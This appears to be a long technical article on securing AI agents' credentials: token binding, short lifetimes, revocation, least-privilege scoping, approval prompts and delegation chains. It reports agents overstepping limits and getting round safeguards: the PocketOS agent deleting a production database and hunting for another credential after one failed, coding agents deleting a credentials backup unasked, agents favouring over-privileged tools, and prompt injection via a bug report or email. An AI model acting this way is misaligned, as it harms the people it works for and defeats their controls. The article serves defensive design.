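Tools can undermine the restriction by passing tokens along. When an agent calls a reporting tool that needs data from a third service, Kasselman and colleagues say the tool should exchange the agent's token for one addressed to that service rather than forward it. They also suggest a way to protect tokens inside a service made up of many small programs, where a copy could end up in a log or crash file. The service exchanges the token on arrival for a transaction token, valid for one transaction with fixed details, such as the amount of a payment, so a thief could not use it to start another transaction or change the amount.

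A token with the correct audience can still come from someone else's agent. Anthropic's *Token reference* covers Claude agents that work in customers' Slack channels and connect to customers' cloud accounts. All these agents get their tokens from the same issuer, and all the tokens for Amazon's cloud have the same audience, so a customer who checked only the signature, issuer, audience and expiry would let in other customers' agents. The customer also has to check the subject, which names the organisation and the agent. Anthropic notes that token-checking libraries don't do this automatically.

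### Tying the token to a key

Proof of possession protects a token that a thief has copied. OAuth has two standard ways to provide it. The newer one is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in RFC 9449. The client creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token, in a claim called `cnf`, for "confirmation". The client then signs a fresh proof for each request to the service. For Ana's pull request at an imaginary code host that supports DPoP, the proof might contain these claims:

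```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.codehost.example/repos/billing-app/pulls",
  "iat": 1791367500,
  "jti": "c91e04d7",
  "ath": "Vx9kQ2..."
}
```

The first two fields give the request's HTTP method and URL. The others hold the time the proof was created, a unique ID for the proof, and a hash of the access token. The service checks that the proof is recent, that it matches the request and the token, and that it was signed with the key identified in `cnf`.

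A thief who captured the token and a proof could reuse them only for the same method and address, and only while the service still accepted the proof as recent. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the thief could put different code in the pull request. The service can prevent this reuse by remembering the serial numbers of proofs it has already accepted or by requiring a one-time value in each proof.

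The older method, in RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the service compares it with the certificate the client used to set up the connection. This avoids signing each request, but, as the previous section explained, mutual TLS fails when a proxy sits between the client and the service. A credential proxy can avoid this problem by holding the certificate and token itself. It can also sign DPoP proofs for the agent.

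| How the thief gets or uses the token | Audience restriction | Proof of possession |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile service receives it from the agent and tries it at another service | Stops him | Stops him |
| He copies it from a log and sends it to the service it was made for | No effect | Stops him |
| Malware copies the token and a file containing its private key | Limits him to one service | No effect |
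| Malware gets the laptop's security chip to sign requests | Limits him to one service | Stops him once the malware loses access to the laptop |

NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against many kinds of token theft, but the service has to support it, and GitHub's installation tokens are plain bearer tokens. A service can also require a certificate without tying the token to it. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes a certificate login in which the client must send both a certificate and a token with each API request, but OpenAI checks them independently. An outsider can't use a stolen token alone, but an insider might be able to use a colleague's token with his own certificate. Binding the token to the colleague's certificate would prevent this.

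### What a shorter life changes

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment in its life, he will have half that life left on average. A key replaced every 90 days would give him 45 days. A 15-minute token, like the one in the sample reply from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, would give him 7.5 minutes, or 1/8,640 as long.

Short lifetimes also help when a thief needs time to find a leaked token. If Ana's agent publishes a token and a stranger finds it *d* minutes later, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L* when *d* is less than *L*. The last column below assumes that *d* is ten minutes.

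| Credential | Lifetime | Mean time left when stolen | Chance it still works ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key replaced every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 99.99% |
| GitHub installation token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 83% |
| OpenRouter's sample token | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 33% |
| Token for Anthropic's Slack agents | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0% |

The assumption of equal likelihood favors the defender, because malware that waits for new tokens gets each one with its full lifetime left. If the agent never stops, short lifetimes also don't reduce the time during which a thief could find a valid token. An agent running continuously for 90 days would use 8,640 consecutive 15-minute tokens. The thief would have to steal a new token each time one expired. That is a burden if he found the token in a log, but not if he controls the session, because an intruder in Ana's harness,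 or in the proxy that holds her tokens, receives each renewal as it arrives.

Expiry also can't prevent a harmful request early in a token's life, and the damage may take very little time. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, and 7.5 minutes is long enough for fifty such calls. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for an authorization check at every tool call, so that a broad credential granted at the start doesn't authorize every later action. Such a check could refuse a deletion at any point in the token's life.

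### Long tasks and the right to renew

If Ana asks for a change that takes six hours, her agent will need several installation tokens in turn. Something must be able to request each new token without involving her, and anyone who steals the credential used for those requests can keep renewing too. That credential can then become the long-lived secret that short-lived tokens were supposed to replace.

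On Ana's laptop, it is often a refresh token. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, an interactive login to its developer platform saves one in a credentials file, next to the current access token. Without a sandbox, Ana's agent could read that file.

The app's private key is even more powerful. It remains valid until someone deletes it, and it can produce tokens for every repository and permission the company has given the app. If the company had put the key on Ana's laptop, anyone who could read the laptop's files could keep getting new tokens after the one-hour limit.

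The OAuth 2.1 draft partly addresses the theft of refresh tokens from clients that have no credentials of their own, such as many programs on laptops. It requires their refresh tokens to be either tied to a key or usable only once. Each time a client uses a single-use token, it receives a replacement. If someone presents the old token again, the authorization server treats this as a sign of theft and cancels the replacement. This catches a thief only when both the thief and the agent try to renew. If the thief takes the token after Ana has closed her laptop for a two-week holiday, he can keep renewing until she returns and the agent tries to renew.

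Ana's company can do better by ending the right to renew along with the session. The token service might refuse any renewal more than eight hours after Ana started the task. An intruder in the harness could pretend the task was still running, so nothing on the laptop must be able to extend the limit. However, an agent doing legitimate work may then have to stop before it finishes and wait for Ana to approve more time.

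Short-lived tokens also make the agent depend on the issuer being available. Anthropic's software for developers first tries to renew a token 120 seconds before it expires. If it can't reach the issuer, it keeps using the old token until 30 seconds are left, then reports an error if renewal still fails. An outage that starts just before the first attempt can therefore stop an agent within about 90 seconds, whereas a stored key would have kept working.

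### Model access without a stored API key

The harness also needs a credential to access the model, and many developers store an API key for this. OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer workload identity federation, in which the model company accepts an identity from a system the customer already runs. Engineers who worked on the IETF draft cited both companies' offerings at the June meeting that Stride and Richer recorded.

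For the overnight agent, an administrator at Ana's company configures the model company's system to trust an issuer, such as the cloud platform Ana's company uses. The administrator also creates a service account, which is an account for software, and sets a rule for which identities may use it. When the agent starts, it gets a short-lived identity token from the cloud platform and sends it to the model company. The model company checks the token against the issuer's public keys and the rule, then returns an access token for the service account, so the agent never needs to store an API key.

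The rules can be quite specific. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for a repository, gives each job an identity token. The sample token in OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* lists the repository, branch, workflow and run number, so it can identify a single session. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* shows a rule that accepts jobs only from the main branch of one repository. A rule that accepted any branch would be risky if a coding agent could upload branches. The agent might change a build script on its own branch, and the script could then use the job's identity to get a token for the model.

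The two companies differ in how long their tokens last and how much they permit:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Longest life of the access token | 1 hour | 24 hours; 1 hour unless the rule specifies otherwise |
| Limit from the identity token | Never outlives it | At most twice the identity token's remaining life, with a minimum of 60 seconds |
| How a workload renews | Repeats the exchange | Repeats the exchange |
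| Permissions | The administrator can narrow those of the service account | One of a few broad scopes |
| Tied to a key | No | No |

The sample identity token in OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* lasts 300 seconds. If the overnight agent exchanged such a token immediately, OpenAI's access token could last at most five minutes and Anthropic's at most ten. Anthropic rejects identity tokens with lifetimes over an hour unless the customer raises that limit, so by default its access tokens last at most about two hours, even if the rule sets a lifetime of 24 hours.

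Anthropic's federated tokens improve on ordinary API keys mainly by expiring sooner. By default, a federated token has the same access as an ordinary API key for the same workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). A narrower scope lets the agent call models but not manage files or skills. There are no finer scopes, such as read-only access.

According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a serial number only once, so a thief who copies the token after the agent has used it cannot use it. If the thief uses it first, the agent's own attempt fails, and the administrator can see the reuse in the account's history. Tokens without serial numbers don't have this protection, and OpenAI's SPIFFE sample has no serial number.

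Federation also helps only if the company removes the old API key. Anthropic's software uses any API key it finds in the environment instead of federation, so a company could set up federation correctly and still depend on the stored key. OpenAI's Codex does the reverse and uses federation if either federation setting is present, though its federation support is still in beta.

Anthropic warns that the arrangement is only as strong as the customer's identity provider. An attacker who controlled that provider could issue himself an identity for any agent. The agent may also still need a stored secret, now to log in to the provider. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software maker WSO2, the agent logs in to WSO2's server with an agent ID and a secret, then exchanges the resulting token for access to Claude. Anyone who copies the secret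 can do the same. The overnight agent avoids this because the cloud platform confirms its identity, as the previous section described, but a laptop has no such platform. For people working interactively, Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* gives a login command as the alternative, which brings back the refresh token in Ana's credentials file.

### Cutting off access early

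If Ana discovers at 10:05 that her agent is following a stranger's instructions, she won't want to wait until 11:00 for its token to expire. A token can stop working in four ways, which differ mainly in how quickly they take effect.

| Method | Delay before access ends | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Up to the token's remaining life | Continues until then |
| Introspection | None if the service asks about every request; otherwise up to the time it keeps an old answer | Stops at the first request after a fresh check |
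| Explicit revocation | Almost none at a service that checks for cancelled tokens; up to the remaining life at one that checks only the signature | Stops at the next request the service rejects |
| Shared signals | The time it takes to notice the problem, send the warning and act on it | The service may end the session, reduce its permissions or check it again |

Relying on expiry alone is the simplest approach. Kasselman and colleagues see short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation. Anthropic's Slack agents work this way, with no list of cancelled tokens and no way for a service to check a token's status. If a customer removes a gateway (its own server that the agents connect to), Claude stops using it at once, but a token issued earlier remains valid for up to ten minutes. The delay can be much longer with federation. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* explains that retiring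 a rule stops new exchanges immediately but leaves existing tokens valid until they expire, which could take an hour by default, or more if the administrator set a longer lifetime.

With introspection, the service asks the authorization server whether a token is still active. Checking on every request stops a revoked token soonest, but it adds a network call each time, and if the authorization server goes down, the service has to refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Many services cache the answers to reduce the load, so a revoked token can keep working until the cached answer expires.

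Explicit revocation means asking the issuer to cancel a token. RFC 7009 defines the standard OAuth request for this. GitHub has its own version, which cancels the installation token sent with the request, so Ana's company needs a copy of the token to cancel it. If the proxy crashes and loses the company's only copy while a thief has another, the company can't cancel just that token. It could suspend the whole installation, but that would interrupt every colleague whose agent uses the app.

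Certificates have a similar weakness. A company can normally add a stolen certificate to a public list of revoked certificates. OpenAI's certificate exchange does not check such lists, so the thief could keep getting access tokens until the certificate expired or an administrator disabled either the matching rule or the authority behind the certificate.

The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is useful when another system detects a problem first. If the company's security software finds malware on Ana's laptop, it can warn the login system, which can send a standard message to every subscribed service. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the messages, including one for a revoked session and one for a device that no longer meets the company's requirements. Kasselman and colleagues would require the receiving service to act "without undue delay" and stop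 relying on any earlier decision it had saved, but they set no time limit. A service that collects its messages every five minutes could respond five minutes late, and one that has not subscribed will not receive the warning.

All four methods affect only future requests. The service may still finish a request it has already accepted, and none of the methods will restore a deleted volume. They can also leave a task half done. If Ana cancels the token after the agent has uploaded its branch but before it opens the pull request, the branch stays in the repository, and someone has to decide whether to keep it.

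Cancelling a token achieves little if the agent's software can get another. GitHub's programming library requests a new installation token when the old one expires. Claude's Slack agents request a new token when a gateway rejects the current one, so the gateway has to block a suspicious agent by name. If it blocked only the token's serial number, it would soon receive a fresh token from the same agent. For the same reason, Ana's company should first stop the token service from renewing her session and then cancel the current token.

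The harness also has to handle the rejection itself, because a model can treat an "invalid token" error as one more obstacle to finishing the job. The agent at PocketOS responded to a credential problem by searching for another credential. Ana's harness should end the run when the token service refuses to renew the token, before the model can look for a way round it.

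## Fitting a token's permissions to the task

Ana's token service can ask GitHub for a token that covers one repository, but someone first has to decide that the bug fix needs only that repository. Her request, "Fix the bug that charges some customers twice," doesn't specify which files, branches or API calls the fix needs, and the agent works out its steps as it reads the code and sees which tests fail.

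People also rarely mention what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents casually asked to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which were junk. Three of them also deleted an old backup of credentials, although nobody had attacked the agents. Rashidi cites rates of up to 17.1% for unrequested actions on harmless tasks.

The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent chooses to do it. Ana's agent could reproduce the double charge with sample data from the repository or with real customer records copied from the production database. If it planned to copy the records, a system that grants exactly what a plan needs would give it access to the database. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions they already have, and to ask for more only if they find none.

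Even a fixed task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets may each be enough, with neither contained in the other, and then somebody has to choose between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope chooses by assigning costs to permissions, but that its designers don't discuss whether there is only one lowest-cost set.

Scope names can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything in `Mail.Read`, although a developer would expect it to.

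### What the bug fix needs

For Ana's task, the permissions are fairly easy to derive by listing the steps. The last column shows what else GitHub's closest permission allows.

| Step | What the agent needs | Closest permission | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | One issue | `issues: read` | Reading every issue in the repository |
| Read the code | The current code | `contents: read` | Reading all branches and their history |
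| Run the tests | Nothing from GitHub | None | Nothing |
| Upload the fix | One new branch | `contents: write` | Changing or deleting other branches, merging pull requests, publishing releases |
| Propose the fix | One new pull request | `pull_requests: write` | Editing, closing and reviewing other pull requests |

The token in the previous section left out `issues: read`, so the agent could not have read the bug report in a private repository. The token also allowed more than the task needed. With `contents: write`, an agent following malicious instructions in a bug report could merge its own pull request before Ana's colleagues see the backdoor. The company can prevent this with a main-branch rule requiring a colleague's approval, but GitHub enforces that rule separately from the token.

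GitHub's older `repo` scope, which `gh` requests by default, is much broader. It covers every repository Ana can reach and lets a program manage collaborators and webhooks, which send a repository's events to other servers. A stranger who controlled the agent could use this access to invite himself into a private project.

### Four ways to set the limits

| Method | Who decides | When | What an attacker can influence |
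|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | An administrator | Before any task | How the agent uses the role, but not what the role allows |
| Rich Authorization Request | The authorization server, usually with Ana's approval | When the agent asks for a token | The details of the request, if the model writes them after reading hostile text |
| Policy engine | Whoever writes the rules | At each call | Which permitted calls the agent makes, and any facts the rules take from untrusted sources |
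| Inferred permissions | A program or model, sometimes with Ana's approval | After her request or after the agent has made a plan | The plan, or any other text used to infer the permissions |

**Fixed roles.** An administrator might define a "coding agent" role that can change code in all 80 of the company's repositories. This is simple to run and audit, but Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, objects that the agent has every tool its role might need, whatever its current task. Noyan would keep the role as an upper limit and add a classifier that selects permissions for each task. Some combinations would also be forbidden, such as reading customer records and sending mail to outsiders in the same task.

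**Rich Authorization Requests.** OAuth scopes are short labels. According to NIST, concern about how coarse and static they are led to Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF standardised as RFC 9396. The client sends a structured description in a parameter called `authorization_details`. For an imaginary code host, Ana's might be:

```
[{
  "type": "code-change",
  "locations": ["https://api.codehost.example"],
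  "identifier": "billing-app",
  "actions": ["read-code", "create-branch", "open-pull-request"],
  "branch_prefix": "agent/double-charge"
}]
```

The standard requires only the `type` field and defines a few others, such as `locations` and `actions`. The code host would have to define the `code-change` type, add the `branch_prefix` field and enforce both. The authorization server can show Ana these details, grant them and put them in the token. It must reject a type it doesn't recognise, so this method works only where the service has defined the type.

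Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents don't change after it is issued, while agents may come up with actions that nobody listed. They propose limiting which resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and checking its current authority at every request. Those checks could include conditions such as the time or the network the agent is using.

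**Policy engines.** A policy engine is a program outside the model that checks a proposed call against written rules. One for Ana's agent might be:

```
allow upload when
  repository is "billing-app"
  and branch starts with "agent/"
  and no changed file is in ".github/workflows"
```

The last line keeps the agent from changing the repository's automated jobs, which may have their own credentials. In the *SMCP* (2026) design, the engine can allow or deny a call, or permit it on a condition, such as masking part of the data or limiting the number of requests. The AuthZEN specification gives services a standard way to request a decision from an engine.

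*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that lets agents use the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its arguments, is authorized. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any customer any amount the payment account allows.

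Rashidi describes one system of such checks, the Open Agent Passport, that reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming that nobody had compromised the system itself. But *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) warns that a call can satisfy every permission rule even though the evidence behind it is out of date. For instance, if a rule lets an agent merge code after the tests pass, the agent might run the tests, edit the code again and then merge the untested changes.

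**Inferred permissions.** Writing rules for every task takes time and skill, so several systems derive the permissions from the request or the agent's plan. A model that does this after reading the hostile bug report might be manipulated into including the cloud keys. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts the permissions before any repository text or tool output is available. Ordinary software then turns the prediction into an upper limit for the whole task. A prediction made this early may miss something the agent later needs.

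Repositories often contain instruction files for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, and these can also request more permissions than a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks such files by removing one requested permission at a time and rerunning the task. If the result still passes the tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. This requires good tests and several runs, so it is better suited to checking a repository's rules than to deciding on each new request.

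### How well do programs and models choose?

MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, leaves the planning to a model but computes the permissions with an ordinary optimisation program. It first reads a service's documentation to find which scopes allow each API method. It then chooses the scopes with the lowest total cost that together allow every call in the plan:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with at least one chosen scope allowing each call

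Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the program chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise. The cost reflects how many methods the scope allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can select more scopes than necessary. Suppose one call accepts either a scope that allows 3 methods or one that allows 8, and a second call accepts only the larger scope. Picking separately would select both scopes, but the larger one is enough. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept more than one scope, so such choices are common.

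Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to pick the scopes. A model wrote the test requests, which ranged from a single call in one application to several calls across three. The proprietary models of late 2025 matched MiniScope's choice in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models did so in 20–34%. The table gives the average number of methods the model's choice allowed, divided by the number MiniScope's choice allowed.

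| Model choosing the scopes | One call | Several calls, one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

Asking a model to choose the scopes was also slower. When a task involved several applications, it took 20.5 seconds with GPT-5, 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, and 4.9 seconds with no permission checks. GPT-5 also needed about 50,000 extra tokens of text, which cost roughly $0.063 per request.

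These results favour MiniScope partly by design, because its own answer is used as the correct one. The number of methods is also a crude measure of danger, because deleting all of Ana's mail counts the same as reading one message. The comparison shows only whether the permissions covered the plan, not whether the agent completed the task.

The same technique found that six of the connectors people were using to link ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 API methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for modifying and deleting mail, although the product only offered reading.

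Most of a coding agent's permissions concern files and commands. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the files that each of 120 terminal tasks would have to read, write or execute. Frontier models often left out permissions the task needed while granting others it didn't use, some of them sensitive. With more reasoning time, each model only made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Models did better when they first simulated the task to find every permission it might need, then checked each one and removed those they could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

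Agents also tend to use more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, when a less privileged one would have worked. According to *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), general safety training doesn't reliably prevent this, but further training aimed at the problem reduces it without making the agent less capable.

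Tight limits can also affect an agent's performance and running cost. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and administrator rights, and found that the effects varied from model to model. The agents had to discover the limits by failing, so a harness that explained them in advance might get better results.

### When the task needs more

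An agent that starts with tight limits will sometimes need more permissions during the run. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with few scopes and requesting others as needed. Suppose Ana's agent finds that the double charge comes from a shared library in a second repository. It now needs to read that repository, which nobody could have known from her request.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between choosing something within the existing permissions and extending them. The agent can use the bug report to choose which file in `billing-app` to look at, because it may already read them all. If the report includes a request for access to another repository, the agent can ask for that access, but only Ana or a rule her company has approved can grant it. The company could, for example, let agents read any shared library without asking but require approval for every change to one.

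Zhu and colleagues give an example of how this can catch an attack. A user asks an agent to reply to an email, and MiniScope requests permission to read mail. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent plans to send the reply and delete the original. MiniScope now requests full access to Gmail. An alert user will refuse, since a reply shouldn't need full access. But sending the reply would have required a second permission anyway, so a busy user might expect another request at this point and approve it.

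Permissions added this way tend to accumulate. MiniScope keeps everything the user has granted for the session when it calculates what else the agent needs, so an agent that needed write access for two minutes can keep it for hours. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this exposure as a separate problem from whether each call was authorized. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws a permission as soon as its subtask is complete. In Ana's case, the agent would lose access to the shared library once it had read the faulty function.

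An agent can also gain permissions by creating a resource that has them. Suppose Ana's company lets her agent start a temporary computer in its cloud to reproduce the bug. Many clouds attach an identity to each new computer. If this one comes with an administrator's identity, an authorized request to start it gives the agent far more access than its token allows. Amazon's and Google's clouds partly address this by requiring separate permission to attach an identity to a resource.

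Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a more general check. A broker outside the agent quarantines each new resource, checks with the provider what it can do, and releases it only if that fits the task's limits. Price is a poor guide to whether a resource fits, because a free account can carry dangerous permissions and a refund doesn't destroy the credential that came with the purchase. In a test, their model accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. However, Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, and the design depends on providers reporting permissions accurately, which some may not do in enough detail.

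### Asking Ana

The best argument for human approval is that only Ana knows what she wanted. A permission table can't show whether she would mind her agent reading the shared library, but asking her takes a few seconds. Her answer also comes from outside the model, so text planted in a bug report can't supply it.

But Ana's attention is limited. In August 2026, NIST compared the problem to an attack on two-step logins, in which someone who has stolen a password sends approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often can get Ana into the habit of approving actions without considering them. The record of her approval is then a poor basis for holding her responsible. NIST also warns that the feature MCP servers use to ask people questions could be used to ask for their passwords.

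Fewer prompts would help. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope interrupted users on 18–60% of requests, depending on how the users responded. One simulated user, played by a language model, saw a quarter as many prompts as when the system asked about each API method separately. Both results measure how often the system asks, and simulated users don't get tired, so neither shows whether real people would keep reading the prompts. Real people's approval rate wouldn't show this either, since a high rate could mean that the requests were reasonable or that nobody was reading them.

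Another approach is to let a model decide which actions are safe enough to go ahead. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier that reduces the number of prompts but missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%). Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on what the missed actions could do, so the classifier is safer alongside a token that can't delete a database.

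NIST mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person reviews and approves in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing the approval while its conditions still hold. Ana might approve "read the shared library and open one pull request in `billing-app`" at the start. The agent would then ask her again only if it needed to go beyond that. With fewer interruptions, she would be more likely to read each request.

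### Which message is the right one?

Suppose Ana also asks her agent to tell the customer who reported the double charge that a fix is ready. The agent needs permission to send mail, and an ordinary mail scope lets it write to anyone. A stricter rule could limit it to that customer's address, but the agent could still promise a refund the company hasn't agreed to, or include another customer's invoice. A system that checks only permissions will let these messages through, because they use the same permission as the message Ana asked for.

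Checking the content of messages can close part of this gap. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who approves a specific summary for a specific recipient. A policy can record both limits, but a token that only grants permission to send mail doesn't enforce them. A proxy could compare the outgoing message with the approved text and block the message if they differ. This works when Ana has read the text beforehand, but requiring her to read it removes much of the benefit of having an agent write it.

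Automatic checks take less of her time. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes unnecessary private data from an agent's tool calls, which might catch the other customer's invoice. The evidence for it is limited because the 90 test scenarios used programmed imitations of four models. Such a filter also cannot determine whether the company has agreed to a refund.

Some mistakes are acceptable if they can be undone. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and can restore earlier versions. Its designers examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that agent tools often forced people to choose between unlimited file access and constant approval requests. With changes that can be undone, Ana can instead let the agent work and inspect the result afterwards. A pull request lets her do the same for code if the agent can't merge it.

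Email is harder to undo because a customer who has read a promise will remember it. The company could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or give the agent permission to save drafts but not send them. Ana would then read the message about the double charge and send it herself.

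## Delegation from a user to an agent and on to other agents

If Ana's agent sends the message about the double charge with her login, the mail server's log names only her. The code host's log has the same gap if the agent uses her login there. For a busy morning, it might look like this:

```
time      user       action             object
10:14:02  user-4821  upload-branch      agent/double-charge
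10:15:11  user-4821  merge              pull request 311
10:16:40  user-4821  delete-branch      release-2.8
10:18:25  user-4821  open-pull-request  agent/double-charge
```

Ana merged pull request 311 while the agent was working on the bug. One of them also deleted a release branch, but the log doesn't show which. Under delegation, the host can record both names:

```
time      subject    actor         action             object
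10:14:02  user-4821  coding-agent  upload-branch      agent/double-charge
10:15:11  user-4821  (none)        merge              pull request 311
10:16:40  user-4821  coding-agent  delete-branch      release-2.8
10:18:25  user-4821  coding-agent  open-pull-request  agent/double-charge
```

The agent deleted the branch. The host can treat a user, Ana, differently from an agent acting for her. For example, it can let Ana delete release branches but refuse when the agent tries to.

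### How a service receives both names

The standard mechanism is OAuth Token Exchange, RFC 8693. A client sends the authorization server one or two tokens and gets a new one back. For Ana's task, the request might contain:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (a token that represents Ana)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
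actor_token        = (a token that represents the coding agent)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = api.codehost.example
scope              = code:read code:write pull-request:create
```

The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can help with that decision, because its issuer can add a claim called `may_act` that names a party allowed to act for her. If the server agrees, it returns an access token, which might decode to this:

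```
{
  "iss": "login.ana-company.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.codehost.example",
  "scope": "code:read code:write pull-request:create",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The subject is still Ana, and the `act` claim identifies the agent as the actor. The actor token is optional. If the client omits it, the new token normally names only Ana, so the standard also supports impersonation.

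The exchange requires one of Ana's tokens as input. If the agent held one with broad access, it could skip the exchange and use that token directly. The company should therefore keep her token in the credential proxy or make it valid only at the authorization server.

### A testing agent and a deployment tool

Suppose the coding agent has finished the fix and asks the company's testing agent to try it. The testing agent runs the tests, then calls a deployment tool to install the program in staging. Ana's authority now passes along three hops, from her to the coding agent, then to the testing agent, and then to the deployment tool.

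The coding agent first gets a token addressed to the testing agent. The testing agent sends this to the authorization server as the subject token, with its own identity as the actor token, and receives a token for the deployment tool:

```
{
  "iss": "login.ana-company.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "deploy.ana-company.example",
  "scope": "staging:deploy",
  "exp": 1791369600,
  "act": {
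    "sub": "testing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the claims nested inside it identify earlier ones. Under RFC 8693, services must ignore those earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. If the deployment tool follows the standard, it can require the caller to be the testing agent, but it can't reject a request because the coding agent was an earlier actor. If the company wants a rule about earlier actors, the authorization server has to apply it before issuing the token.

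### Authority may only shrink

Passing authority along is safe only if nobody can pass on more than they hold. If *P*ₙ is the set of permissions at hop *n* and *t*ₙ is their expiry time, attenuation requires:

*P*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₙ and *t*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *t*ₙ

The authorization server can enforce this by granting only those requested permissions that the previous hop also had, and by choosing the earlier of the two expiry times. For Ana's task, which concerns only `billing-app`, the result might be:

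| Hop | Receives authority | Asks for | Gets | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding agent | `code:read`, `code:write`, `pull-request:create`, `test:run`, `staging:deploy` | All five | 11:00 |
| 2 | Testing agent | `code:read`, `test:run`, `staging:deploy`, until 10:40 | All three | 10:40 |
| 3 | Deployment tool | `staging:deploy`, `production:deploy`, until noon | `staging:deploy` | 10:40 |

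At the last hop, the server drops `production:deploy` because the testing agent never had it, and shortens the expiry from noon to 10:40. RFC 8693 leaves these decisions to the authorization server's policy, so the company has to configure this rule. It also has to define what counts as a smaller permission, and scope names are an unreliable guide to that, as Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` showed.

Under this rule, the coding agent must hold `staging:deploy` to pass it on, even though its own job doesn't include deploying, so a hostile bug report might persuade it to deploy directly. The deployment tool can prevent this by accepting the permission only when the current actor is the testing agent. The company could instead give the testing agent its own permanent permission for staging, but then the testing agent would have authority from two sources and could use the wrong one, as Hardy's compiler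 did.

Comparing permissions hop by hop also fails to enforce limits on totals. Suppose Ana allows ten deployments, and her agent passes a limit of ten to each of two testing agents. Neither agent's limit exceeds the original, but together they can deploy twenty times. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks a session's history and budgets to prevent this. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time. If it checked two requests at once when only one deployment remained, it could approve both.

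### Letting the holder narrow the token

With nested actor claims, the authorization server must be online at every hop. If a coding agent starts 20 testing agents and each calls five services, passing on the authority takes 20 token exchanges and reaching the services takes 100 more. An outage at the authorization server would stop all the agents once their current tokens expired.

Transaction tokens, which fix the details of a single transaction, need fewer exchanges. A special issuer creates one when a request enters a trust domain, and each service passes it to the next. The token contains the fixed details, Ana's identity and a transaction number. But a service that only forwards the token doesn't add its name, so an investigator has to get the list of hops from the services' logs. The token also covers only calls inside the domain.

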